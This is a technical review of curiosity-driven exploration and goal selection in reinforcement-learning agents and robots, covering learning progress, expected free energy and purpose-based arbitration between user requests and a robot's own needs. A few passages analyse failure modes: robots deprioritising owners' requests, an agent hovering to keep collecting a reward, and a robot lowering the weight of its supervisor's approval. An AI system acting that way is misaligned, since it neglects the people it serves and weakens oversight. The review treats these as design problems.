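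*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a version that does plan for future changes in belief. With at least two presses left, it would try the first untried button at any $k$, because the expected reward justifies the trial. But it could still waste a press on the second button if $k$ is low. Wei points out that the reward part of this version matches Bayes-adaptive planning, and the information term makes the full version differ from it.

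Setting the strength of preferences may still be easier than tuning an ordinary bonus. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) acknowledges that this strength acts as an exploration weight, but on three problems its agent succeeded in every run across a tenfold range of strengths. The best weight for an ordinary bonus changed from problem to problem.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) use an explicit weight in *Curiosity is Knowledge*. They prove that, under further conditions, a large enough weight ensures that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its total regret stays within a bound. The bound also grows with any error in the agent's estimate of what counts as regret. If regret in the first button example is the shortfall from 1, their condition requires a weight of at least 0.72 on the first press, although 0.15 is enough to make the agent try the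 untried button. They acknowledge that the condition may be stricter than necessary.

They also tested several weights for tracing a chemical plume with sensors that stop working properly at high concentrations. The weight had to be larger when the readings revealed less about the unknown quantities, but too large a weight made the estimates worse. Adapting the weight automatically remains an open problem.

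### Where does the information term come from?

Supporters of active inference say that the information term follows from the free-energy principle. This principle holds that living things keep their variational free energy low, which is an upper limit on how surprising their observations are. They argue that an agent that does this should also choose actions that will keep its free energy low in the future, and they take expected free energy to be the quantity it should minimise.

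Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that last step. They compare expected free energy with what they consider the natural extension of free energy into the future:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{free energy of the future}&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln Q(x\mid o)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)\bigr],\\
\text{expected free energy}&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln Q(x\mid \pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)\bigr].
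\end{aligned}$$

The first formula uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, as the original free energy does, and the second uses its beliefs before. Replacing the first with the second subtracts the expected information gain. Without that subtraction, they argue, the agent would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible, so the term that makes it explore has been built into the formula. They propose starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants, which leads to the same information term. They object to the derivation but accept that the term is useful.

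Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) derive expected free energy in a new way in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They give the agent's model "epistemic priors" that favour plans and observations expected to be informative. Minimising ordinary free energy then amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. Planning and perception then follow one principle, but exploration is still an added assumption, because the researchers chose the priors to produce the information terms.

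### When a different reward serves the goal better

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed the optimal reward framework, and Jonathan Sorg developed it in a 2011 thesis. In this framework, an agent with limited abilities can do better at the designer's goal if it maximises a different reward. Suppose an agent can't take into account what it would learn from pressing a button. It expects 0.5 points from an untried button and 0.6 from a familiar one, so it never tries the first and earns 6 points in ten presses. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 to the first press of the untried button, the agent compares 0.7 with 0.6 and tries it. It then earns an average of 7.7 points in ten presses, not counting the bonus.

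*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) states the general problem, which in simplified notation is

$$\eta^{*}=\arg\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T\sim p(\mathcal T)}\bigl[G_{\mathcal T}(\eta)\bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the intrinsic reward, $p(\mathcal T)$ is a distribution of tasks, and $G_{\mathcal T}(\eta)$ is the task reward that an agent trained with that intrinsic reward collects over its lifetime, including while it is learning.

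Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) argues that a limited agent often won't learn that policy anyway, so a reward that changes which policy is best may lead to a better result. In its method, the policy learns from the sum of the task reward and an intrinsic reward, while a second update adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward the policy earns.

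Finding a good intrinsic reward also takes computation. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes later work by Sorg's group on when an agent should use its computation to improve its reward and when to plan its next actions. An ideal planner would not need a separate drive, but a well-chosen one can help real agents because their computation is limited.

### Tasks nobody has specified

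An agent that explores only for the sake of its assigned goal has no use for information when it has no task and expects none. A household robot in this position would have no reason to open a drawer before its owner asked for something.

The designer could give the robot probabilities for later tasks. If learning to open a jar takes five minutes and would save an hour when the owner asks for it, practising is worthwhile if the chance of being asked is above one in twelve. But someone has to supply that probability, as with $p(\mathcal T)$ in the optimal reward framework, and an open-ended robot may get requests that nobody thought to include. Reward-free exploration does not need these probabilities, but it isn't feasible for any robot in a real kitchen.

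Tschantz and colleagues compared what different agents learned in simulations of a bacterium that navigates by chemical signals. Agents that pursued only their goal learned compact models of what mattered for it, but could get stuck when a poor early model led to behaviour that kept the model poor. Agents that sought only information learned accurate, exhaustive models but used their data less efficiently. Active inference agents, whose goal guided their exploration, learned compact models without getting stuck. That is an advantage while the goal stays the same, but a model that leaves out whatever the current goal doesn't require may prepare the agent poorly for a different one.

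An active inference agent can explore without a task. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) notes that removing the preferences from the agent's objective leaves only expected information gain. But exploration is then a separate drive, with no assigned goal to determine what is worth learning.

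## How does an agent choose between its own goals and goals people give it?

When the owner of an autotelic household robot makes a request, the robot adds it to the goals it has set itself, such as opening a drawer or stacking two cups. How much the robot practices the requested task depends on the rule it uses to pick its next goal.

### Choosing by learning progress

Many autotelic agents pick goals by learning progress, which here means the recent change in their success rate. They repeat a cycle:

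1. The agent generates possible goals or takes them from a list.
2. It estimates its recent progress on each goal.
3. It picks one at random, with higher odds for goals on which it has progressed faster.
4. It practises that goal for an episode.
5. It records whether it succeeded and updates its estimates.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, give goal $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{\epsilon}{N}+(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_{j}|LP_j|},$$

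where $N$ is the number of goals, $\epsilon$ is the share of choices made purely at random, and $LP_i$ is the success rate in the latest tests of goal $i$ minus the success rate in the tests before those. The random choices let the agent notice when a goal that used to be too hard has become learnable. Because the formula uses absolute values, the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that leaving the absolute values out may make exploration less efficient.

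Suppose the robot has four goals and makes 20% of its choices at random:

| Goal | Recent progress | Share of practice | Share if the user's progress counts tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer (mastered) | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Stack cups (the robot's own goal) | 0.15 | 76% | 39% |
| Open a jar that is glued shut (impossible) | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Load the dishwasher (the user's goal) | 0.02 | 14% | 51% |

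The user's goal gets a random share of $0.2/4$, or 5%, plus $0.8\times0.02/0.17$, or about 9%. The robot practises stacking cups more than five times as much as loading the dishwasher, because the formula doesn't represent what the user wants. Loading a dishwasher takes many steps, so progress is slow however useful the skill is. Less practice also reduces improvement between tests, which lowers the goal's share further.

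If the robot had only these four goals, its progress on stacking cups would fall to zero once it had mastered the task, and the user's dishwasher goal would then get 85% of the practice. But an open-ended robot keeps finding new things to learn, and some of them will be as quick to learn as stacking cups. The dishwasher goal is slower to learn, so it may never become the robot's top priority.

Multiplying the user's progress by ten makes sense if the designer wants to maximise a weighted sum of success rates, $\sum_i w_i C_i$, because practising goal $i$ raises the sum by roughly $w_i$ times the progress on that goal. A factor of ten therefore gives the user's skill ten times the weight of any other. But the multiplier has no effect when progress is zero, which happens before the robot's first success, when it most needs practice, and again once it has mastered the skill. To guarantee the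 user's goal more than the random 5%, the designer has to reserve a share of practice for it.

The estimates are also noisy. If the robot's true success rate at a goal stays at 50%, comparing its last 100 attempts with the 100 before will still show an average change of about 0.056 by chance, nearly three times the real progress on the dishwasher.

Researchers use learning progress anyway because an agent can't follow the ideal rule in practice. In the strategic student problem, a student divides limited study time among several subjects to get the best average mark. According to Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, the best division depends heavily on how fast the student will learn each subject in future, which the student can't know. Recent progress is an easily measured substitute. *The Curious U*, a review of theories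 of curiosity, notes that learning progress is optimal only under specific assumptions and that researchers have no standard definition of it. The average mark also counts every subject equally, whereas an owner who has asked an agent for one skill does not.

### From a few kinds of goal to 25,000

CURIOUS was an early deep-learning agent of this type. It controlled a simulated robot arm facing two cubes and had four kinds of goals: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it, and stacking one on the other. The agent spent 10% of its episodes testing itself to measure its progress. It used the resulting probabilities to choose both what to attempt and which stored experience to learn from, so it attempted goals with little progress less often and also trained on them less.

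The rule worked as intended. When Colas and colleagues shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training, its success at pushing that cube dropped, which led it to practice that goal more. It regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose goals at random. In another test, the researchers added up to seven kinds of impossible goal, with cubes that moved around out of reach. The more kinds they added, the greater the rule's advantage over random choice.

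All the goals in these tests were worth the same. Colas and colleagues describe their approach as "do whatever you want, but be curious", in contrast to agents that must comply with an engineer's wishes. An agent can also reduce the competition between goals by learning about all of them from every step, as Matthews and colleagues' agent does. But a robot that mostly stacks cups would still learn little about loading the dishwasher, because it rarely sees it.

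CURIOUS could test itself on each kind of goal because there were so few. Goals expressed in language are far more numerous, and most of them may be impossible. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, address this by training a language model to predict the agent's success. Their agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. A second copy reads a goal and converts it into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the probability of success. Both learn from the outcomes of recent episodes. MAGELLAN also stores earlier versions of this predictor, and its estimate of progress is the difference between the current prediction and an old one:

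$$\widehat{LP}(g)=\bigl|C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\bigr|.$$

Goals with similar meanings come to have similar numbers, so one success at growing a carrot also raises the prediction for growing a potato, even if the agent has never tried to grow one.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, feeds plants to herbivores and feeds herbivores to carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, so "grow lion" is impossible if the scene contains no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

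Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with several other ways of choosing goals. One picked goals at random. Another kept a separate record of successes for each goal, which provides no information about goals the agent hasn't tried. A third pooled the records within groups defined by experts, with all the impossible goals in one group. Testing the agent on every goal would also work, but a single round of tests would take 25,000 episodes, so the researchers did not train agents that way.

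Over 500,000 episodes and eight repetitions, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. Methods with expert groups learned faster, partly because they made their random choices among groups and so rarely picked an impossible goal. The share of goals MAGELLAN chose at random fell from 100% at the start to 20%. Because four in five goals were impossible, random choice at that 20% rate still assigned impossible goals in 16% of all episodes.

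On goals that the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the separate records. Its largest error was 0.30, on carnivores. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals, and the agent learned about as fast as it did with the expert groups. When they replaced the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them, the agent found the next learnable goals sooner with the expert groups than with MAGELLAN.

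A household robot with such a predictor could immediately estimate how fast it would learn a newly requested skill, but the estimate would not measure how much the request mattered. MAGELLAN's objective is the average success rate over all goals, so one request among 25,000 counts for 0.004% of it. Random choice would also rarely select a particular request from a list that long. If 20% of choices were random, a goal with no estimated progress would come up about four times in 500,000 episodes. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled game to real open-ended learning.

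### Learnable but not worth learning

Learning progress steers an agent away from goals that are impossible or already mastered, but many of the remaining goals are pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. It could make progress on each one indefinitely without learning anything people would care about.

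OMNI adds a filter to task sampling based on learning progress. It gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the sampling weight of every task judged boring by 0.001 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game of gathering materials and making tools. They took 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions of up to five steps. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. These are the median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs:

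| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent that used learning progress alone, although it seldom practised them. An agent that has learned to collect wood and make tools probably needs little extra practice to collect five pieces of wood instead of one. The filter did almost as well as an ideal one that the researchers wrote by hand. This comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the researchers had decided which tasks were boring and included examples of such choices in their instructions to the language model. The filter also worked on two other types of boring task, which were combinations of interesting tasks and the same task under another name.

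In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. When told that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple, it suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. The agent learned more tasks this way than agents given random ones. Many of the random tasks were long and arbitrary, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink, then slicing bread, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Crafter result.

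An owner may ask a robot to do something useful that people in general find dull, such as clearing the same table every evening. If the language model rated the user's goal in the four-goal example as boring, the factor of 0.001 would reduce that goal's chance of being chosen to the 5% it gets from random selection. A filter for interest improves the robot's choice among its own goals, but the designer should exempt requests from it.

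### Learning from a teacher

The strategic student can also choose how to study. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, built a simulated robot that chooses what to practise, whether to practise alone and which teacher to ask. Their method, SGIM-ACTS, divides recent progress by a cost:

$$\text{interest}=\frac{\text{recent progress}}{\text{cost}}.$$

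The robot divided the progress from each option by a penalty, which was 1 for practising alone and 2 for asking a teacher. If practising alone had recently brought progress of 0.03 and a teacher's help 0.05, the robot would tend to practise alone, because 0.03 is more than half of 0.05.

The robot had one joint and learned to throw a ball to different places or set it down at different angles. One teacher was good at throwing and two were good at placing, but the robot misread part of the second placing teacher's movements. It could copy a teacher's movement or try to get the same result in its own way. Over 8,000 actions, it made smaller errors than robots limited to any single strategy. It rarely copied the movements it misread, but it aimed for that teacher's results as often as the other placing teacher's. It also relied more on its own practice as it learned.

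The robot was very simple, its teachers were simulated, and the costs were arbitrary. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes a successor that can also learn how to break a task down, either alone or from a teacher. Both robots decide when to ask, so a teacher can offer help but cannot insist on a goal.

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated arm five blocks, which it could arrange in about 70,000 ways. The agent chose its own goal in most episodes, but in a fixed share of episodes, a simulated tutor chose it instead. The tutor first proposed an arrangement that the agent had already discovered. If the agent built it, the tutor then proposed one that was new to the agent and one block-move away.

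The agent never discovered towers of four or five blocks without the tutor, but it mastered all 11 classes of arrangement in the test when the tutor took part in only 0.2% of episodes. Agents with a tutor in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one that always followed the tutor. Choosing goals by learning progress could not replace the tutor, because an agent can measure progress only on goals it has already come across.

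The 0.2% figure understates the tutor's influence. The agent stored the tutor's goals that it had failed, and the researchers set it to spend half of its own episodes practising them while any remained. When they removed this practice, 0.2% was no longer enough. The tutor also had a complete map of the possible arrangements and a list of those the agent had found, which a robot's owner would not have.

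The agent and its tutor both aimed to master as many arrangements as possible, so the experiment does not test what happens when their aims differ. In the current version of *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues point out that this agent pursues a tutor's goal immediately. They think a mechanism for choosing between the agent's goals and the tutor's is still missing, and they expect that different settings of it would make some agents more teachable than others.

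### People with and without an assigned goal

Ten and colleagues compared self-chosen and assigned learning in people. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of monsters, guessing which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 practice rounds with each family, the participants played 250 rounds with any families they chose. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and left the other group free to choose as they liked.

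| | Free choice | Told of a test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 186 | 196 |
| Time on the easiest family | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Time on the random family | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Final score, weighted by difficulty | 0.721 | 0.756 |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 52 (28%) | 88 (45%) |

The assigned goal improved learning overall, but it also led people to spend more than a third of their time on a family they could not learn because it was random. They had some reason to try, since the instructions covered all four families and did not mention the randomness.

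Ten and colleagues then fitted each person's choices with a formula that combined recent success rate on a family with recent learning progress. For most people, the two together explained the choices better than either alone. The assigned goal shifted people's preference from easier families towards harder ones, but it did not measurably change how much weight they gave to progress. Among people who sought out difficulty, 64% of those guided mainly by progress mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by their success rate. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues likewise found that people stayed longer with an activity when they were making more progress.

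Both groups in the monster game were there to learn, and everyone received a dollar regardless of score. The experiment therefore compares two ways of organising study and does not show how people weigh curiosity against a chore.

### Which goals should come first?

The main argument for letting an agent choose its own goals is that it may learn skills nobody would have thought to assign. Sigaud and colleagues describe IMAGINE, an agent that receives a tutor's descriptions of what it has just done, such as "you grasped a red rose". It treats each description as a possible goal, then swaps words that occur in similar sentences to invent goals the tutor never mentioned. Practising these made it explore more widely and handle unfamiliar combinations better. Letting an agent choose its own goals also saves people from having to keep supplying tasks at the right difficulty. In *Help Me Explore*,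 the agent reached its tutor's goals sooner when it spent some time practising independently than when it was instructed constantly.

These are reasons to let a robot choose what to practice when nobody needs its help, but they are much weaker reasons to let it put off a request. Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard to people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Learning progress can't replace that regard, because it measures how fast the robot is improving at a task, not whether anyone wants the task done.

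The selection rules in this section also govern practice, whereas people often want a request carried out immediately. Raising the dishwasher's share to 51% is a sensible way to train the skill, but a robot whose owner has just asked for the dishes to go in would do something else about half the time. A robot needs a separate rule for carrying out requests, such as ranking them above its own goals, and can still use learning progress to choose what to practise between requests.

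Always putting people's requests first also has a drawback, as researchers found in the random monsters study. A robot that did this could spend all its free time trying to open a jar that is glued shut. Its progress record would show that practice was not helping, but not whether the task was impossible or only too hard for now. In *Help Me Explore*, goals that were too hard at first became learnable once a tutor proposed an easier step, so a robot that has stopped improving at a requested task has good reason to ask its owner for help before it gives up.

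## How do robots rank human purposes against their own needs?

A robot that always puts its owner's requests above its own goals will eventually run out of power while carrying out a request, so charging the battery must sometimes come first. The owner may also have made several requests and set limits that apply to all of them. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, sets out a framework in which a robot could rank the requests, the limits and its own needs.

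### Purposes, needs and missions

The designer hardwires the robot's needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns its missions from people, who might want it to sort fruit into different containers, for example. Some needs keep the robot working, and a designer might track these with numbers for the battery level and the condition of the wheels and gripper. Other needs are social, such as a museum robot's need to engage visitors, and some are ethical limits. Still others concern knowledge, such as how novel the robot's surroundings are. Curiosity is therefore one need among several in this framework, and a designer can rank it below a mission.

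Each purpose has a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number, usually between 0 and 1. For "some apples in a basket on the table", the utility could rise with the number of apples and fall as the basket gets further from the right spot. An outcome to avoid, such as a broken plate, has negative utility. The designer sets a need's utilities directly, while a mission inherits them from the person's purpose.

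None of this refers to particular objects, so in each new place the robot has to find out which local states satisfy its needs and missions. Baldassarre and colleagues call this grounding. Sorted fruit might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one home, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. While it explores, the robot stores states with high utility as local goals. It can then practise reaching them with the reward

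$$r(o)=u\bigl(f(o)\bigr),$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $f$ translates the observation into the terms of the mission, and $u$ is the mission's utility function. The owner can move house without having to explain the purpose again, although the robot has to find new goals there.

The framework also includes a test of whether the robot has understood. Let $P$ be the set of outcomes that satisfy the person's purpose and $M$ the set that satisfies the robot's mission. Each set corresponds to certain states of the world:

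$$S_{\text{person}}=\{s: f_{\text{person}}(s)\in P\},\qquad S_{\text{robot}}=\{s: f_{\text{robot}}(s)\in M\}.$$

The two functions differ because the person and the robot have different senses. The robot is aligned with the purpose if the two sets of states, $S_{\text{person}}$ and $S_{\text{robot}}$, are the same in every setting, a condition Baldassarre and colleagues call triangular alignment. Suppose the purpose is an empty table and the robot's camera can't detect clear glass. A table with one clear glass on it then belongs to $S_{\text{robot}}$ but not to $S_{\text{person}}$, so the robot is not aligned even if it learned the right definition of an empty table.

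Only an outside observer who knows both sets can apply the test, and an owner can usually check only a few states. Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a partial match may be good enough and suggest developing ways to measure the overlap. The test also covers only one purpose at a time, so a robot could pass it for clearing the table and still break plates in the process, unless it also has a need or mission to avoid breaking things.

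### Three arbitration rules

The first rule is a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must fully satisfy some needs before others influence what it does. The researchers' example is a robot that must avoid hurting people or damaging objects while it cleans the house. A recurring need is harder to place in such a hierarchy. If "fully satisfied" means a 100% charge, a robot that ranks its battery first will never leave the charger, so the designer must count a lower charge as enough.

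The second rule is a softmax, which picks a need or mission at random but favours those with a high priority and a high utility at the moment. If need or mission $i$ has priority $p_i$ and currently offers utility $u_i$, the robot picks it with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{\,p_iu_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,p_ju_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. As $T$ approaches zero, the robot always picks the largest product of priority and utility.

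The third rule applies when one state can serve several purposes at once. The robot then looks for the state with the highest weighted sum:

$$U(s)=\sum_i p_i\,u_i(s).$$

Adding up the scores for each purpose lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. If clearing the table earns 10 points and breaking a plate loses 4, a robot that does both scores 6, while one that does nothing scores 0. A sum is therefore unsuitable for a limit that people don't want traded away.

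The right ranking depends on the time of day and on who is in the room. Safety, for example, should count for more when children or animals are around. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend handling such changes by adjusting the priorities, which compare one purpose with another, and leaving the utility functions alone. A utility function compares outcomes within a single purpose, such as three apples in the basket against one.

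Keeping a mission's priority separate from its utilities is not mathematically necessary, since halving the priority has the same effect on the softmax as halving all the utilities. But the utilities are also the robot's record of what the person asked for, and a robot that rewrote them whenever something else became urgent would lose that record. A fixed utility function can still produce changing values. For example, the utility of charging rises as the battery drains.

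### The battery scenario

Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot that has a social need and an energy need. It can also be given one mission, but it starts without one. The robot moves around simple grid worlds that each contain a person and a charger. The social need has a utility of 1 wherever the robot sees a smiling person. The energy need has utility only while the robot touches the charger, and that utility equals the missing share of the charge, so a battery at 30% gives 0.7. Without a mission, the robot visits the person during the day and recharges when its battery is low.

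The user then watches the robot and refines what it should do. The mission's priority starts at 10, against 2 for energy, and later drops to 5, which makes charging relatively more important.

The scenario is an illustration and not an experiment, but it is easy to calculate what the softmax would do in it. Suppose the battery is down to 10%, so charging offers a utility of 0.9, and the mission offers its full utility of 1. Leaving the social need aside, at $T=1$ and a mission priority of 10,

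$$\Pr(\text{charge})=\frac{e^{2\times0.9}}{e^{2\times0.9}+e^{10\times1}}\approx 0.0003 .$$

The robot chooses to charge 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,600 choices. Lowering the mission's priority to 5 raises this to 3.9%, or about once in 26. At that priority, even an empty battery would raise it only to 4.7%, because the utility of charging can't go above 1. The robot will therefore probably still run out of power unless it can make dozens of choices on the last 10% of its charge.

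A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem:

| Mission priority | Temperature | Chance of charging at 10% battery | Chance of charging at full battery |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 31% | 27% |
| 5 | 10 | 42% | 38% |

At a temperature of 10, the robot often charges when it needs to, but it goes to the charger almost as often when the battery is full.

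Fixed priorities therefore do not protect an urgent need. The priority of energy has to rise as the battery runs down. For the robot to choose charging over a mission with priority 10 99% of the time when the battery is at 10%, energy would need a priority of about 16 instead of 2. Alternatively, charging could rank strictly above the mission once the battery falls below, say, 20%. Both solutions fit the framework, but somebody has to write the rule that changes the ranking.

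The absolute size of the priorities also affects the robot's choice. Halving both, from 10 and 2 to 5 and 1, leaves the mission five times as important as energy but raises the chance of charging from 0.03% to 1.6%, an increase that an owner who thinks of priorities as a ranking would not expect.

The weighted sum can do better if the robot finds a state that serves both purposes. Suppose it can put the plates in the dishwasher, for a mission utility of 1, or stack them on a counter next to the charger, for a mission utility of 0.8 and a charging utility of 0.9. With a mission priority of 10 and a charging priority of 2, the dishwasher scores 10 and the counter 9.8. If the user lowers the mission priority to 5, the dishwasher scores 5 and the counter 5.8, so the robot chooses the counter and charges its battery.

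### Letting the robot search for its own weights

Owners can't be expected to find the right numbers by calculation. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021), in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy*, had a physical robot adjust them while it worked. In their design, each purpose has a drive, which is a signal that the purpose is still unsatisfied, and a coefficient that sets how much the drive counts. The designer provides the starting coefficients, and the robot then repeats a simple search:

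1. It decides at random whether to keep its current coefficients or try new ones.
2. If it tries new ones, it works with them for 500 time steps.
3. It measures how well it satisfied its drives overall.
4. It keeps the new coefficients if the result was better than before.

The robot, a Baxter, had to assemble as many valid parts as possible. It had three drives, the first for assembled parts in the storage area and the second for the approval of a human supervisor, who signaled it with a gesture. The third was called an energy drive but depended on the light level in the room, because the robot relied on its cameras. Each drive's coefficient started at 0.5. For the first 20 of 40 trials the robot only had to assemble parts, and after that it also had to show them to the supervisor.

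Romero and colleagues report that the robot adjusted the relative strengths of its drives when the task changed, and that whether it worked properly depended on the order of the coefficients, not their absolute values. That would make ranking much easier than with the softmax. However, each drive in this test was either satisfied or not, so the finding may not hold for needs that vary by degree, such as battery charge. The published graph shows one sequence of 40 trials, though a poster by Romero and colleagues also mentions 30 independent repetitions.

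The search makes the ranking depend on how overall satisfaction is measured. That measure must not depend on the coefficients being adjusted, or the robot could improve its result by lowering the weight of any drive it was failing to satisfy, including the supervisor's approval. A working robot that tries out weights will also sometimes act on bad ones. In an assembly job that wastes a few parts, but a household robot shouldn't test weights that rank avoiding injury last for 500 steps.

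### Turning a request into weighted missions

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that uses three language models to get a robot's missions and their weights from conversation. The first restates the user's request and asks questions until the user confirms that it has the meaning right. The second splits the result into missions and gives each a weight. The third writes a formula for each mission's drive, which should be zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grow as the robot gets further from it. The robot's own control system then learns how to reduce the drives, so the language models never choose its movements.

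For the request to arrange two apples by colour, the system produced four missions:

| Mission | Weight | The drive is zero when |
|---|---:|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | the gripper is holding something at the red apple's position |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | the apple is past the middle of the table |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | the gripper is holding something at the green apple's position |
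| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | the apple is short of the middle |

The drive for the second mission is $\max(0,\,0.5-x_{\text{red}})$, where $x_{\text{red}}$ is the red apple's position across a table of width 1. When the apple is at 0.2, the drive is 0.3, and it shrinks to zero as the robot moves the apple to the middle.

The weights are supposed to express how important each mission is to the user's purpose, but here they follow the order of the steps, because the language model is instructed to give later missions higher weights. This helps the robot finish the sequence. It can't hold both apples at once, so the four drives are never all zero, and the higher weights keep it from going back to pick up the red apple again. But the same weights would be misleading if compared with the robot's needs. If charging had a weight of 0.5, the robot would have more reason to interrupt its work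 on the red apple than on the green one, even though the owner cares about both equally. A system that ranks missions against needs should store order and importance separately.

The researchers tested the conversation with 45 vague requests they wrote themselves, 15 for each of three tasks. They compared the system's final description of the task with a detailed one they had prepared, using a standard measure on which 1 means identical meaning. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When a person answered the system's questions, scores became high and stable on all three tasks. Adding a picture of the intended result barely changed the final score but reduced the average number of rounds of questions from 4.5 to 3.

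An expert then checked the missions and drives by hand. The system did very well at sorting cylinders by colour, but 6 of the 15 sets of drives for stacking cylinders by size were invalid. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace these failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the conversation. When they gave the system a clear description several times, it wrote essentially the same valid drives each time, whereas an ambiguous one often led to different drives. An easy way to catch ambiguity would therefore be for the system to write the drives several times and go back to the user if they differ, though the researchers have only suggested this.

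The final test connected the system to a robot, both in simulation and in a physical setup. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently finished in three or four steps, which was close to the minimum and fewer than it needed when guided by novelty alone. The generated drives can clearly direct a robot, but the mission never competed with an urgent need, so the test did not measure how the robot ranks the two.

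### Pointing curiosity at the purpose

A robot faces fewer conflicts between its own needs and its owner's purposes if its curiosity already leads it towards what the owner wants. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) tested this idea in simulation. The user's purpose was a class of tasks, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and the robot did not know while exploring which tasks it would get later.

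The design builds on LEXA, an agent that learns a world model and trains two policies with it. One explores, and the other learns to reach states shown in pictures from the agent's own experience. The new system adds the purpose as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the user's spoken purpose into text.
2. A vision model lists the objects on the table and their positions.
3. A language model picks out the objects that matter for the purpose.
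4. The robot's arm starts each attempt near one of those objects.
5. The exploring policy maximises three equally weighted rewards.

Apart from a common factor, the combined reward is

$$r=r_{\text{novelty}}+r_{\text{near}}+r_{\text{lift}} .$$

The novelty reward measures how much several predictions of the world model disagree. The second reward is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when the robot has lifted such an object by at least 5 centimetres. The robot keeps earning the second reward for as long as the gripper stays close, so in principle the arm could hover beside the cube, just as the agent in the corridor stays with its bonus. This would do limited harm, because these rewards train only the exploring policy, and the other policy still learns to reach whatever goal it is given.

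The test used a robot arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. Each of the 24 goals was a picture. Six showed arm postures, two showed the arm reaching a cube, eight showed a cube pushed to a new place and eight showed a cube in a box. The researchers compared their system with plain LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, a later agent that starts near objects and tries to change its surroundings.

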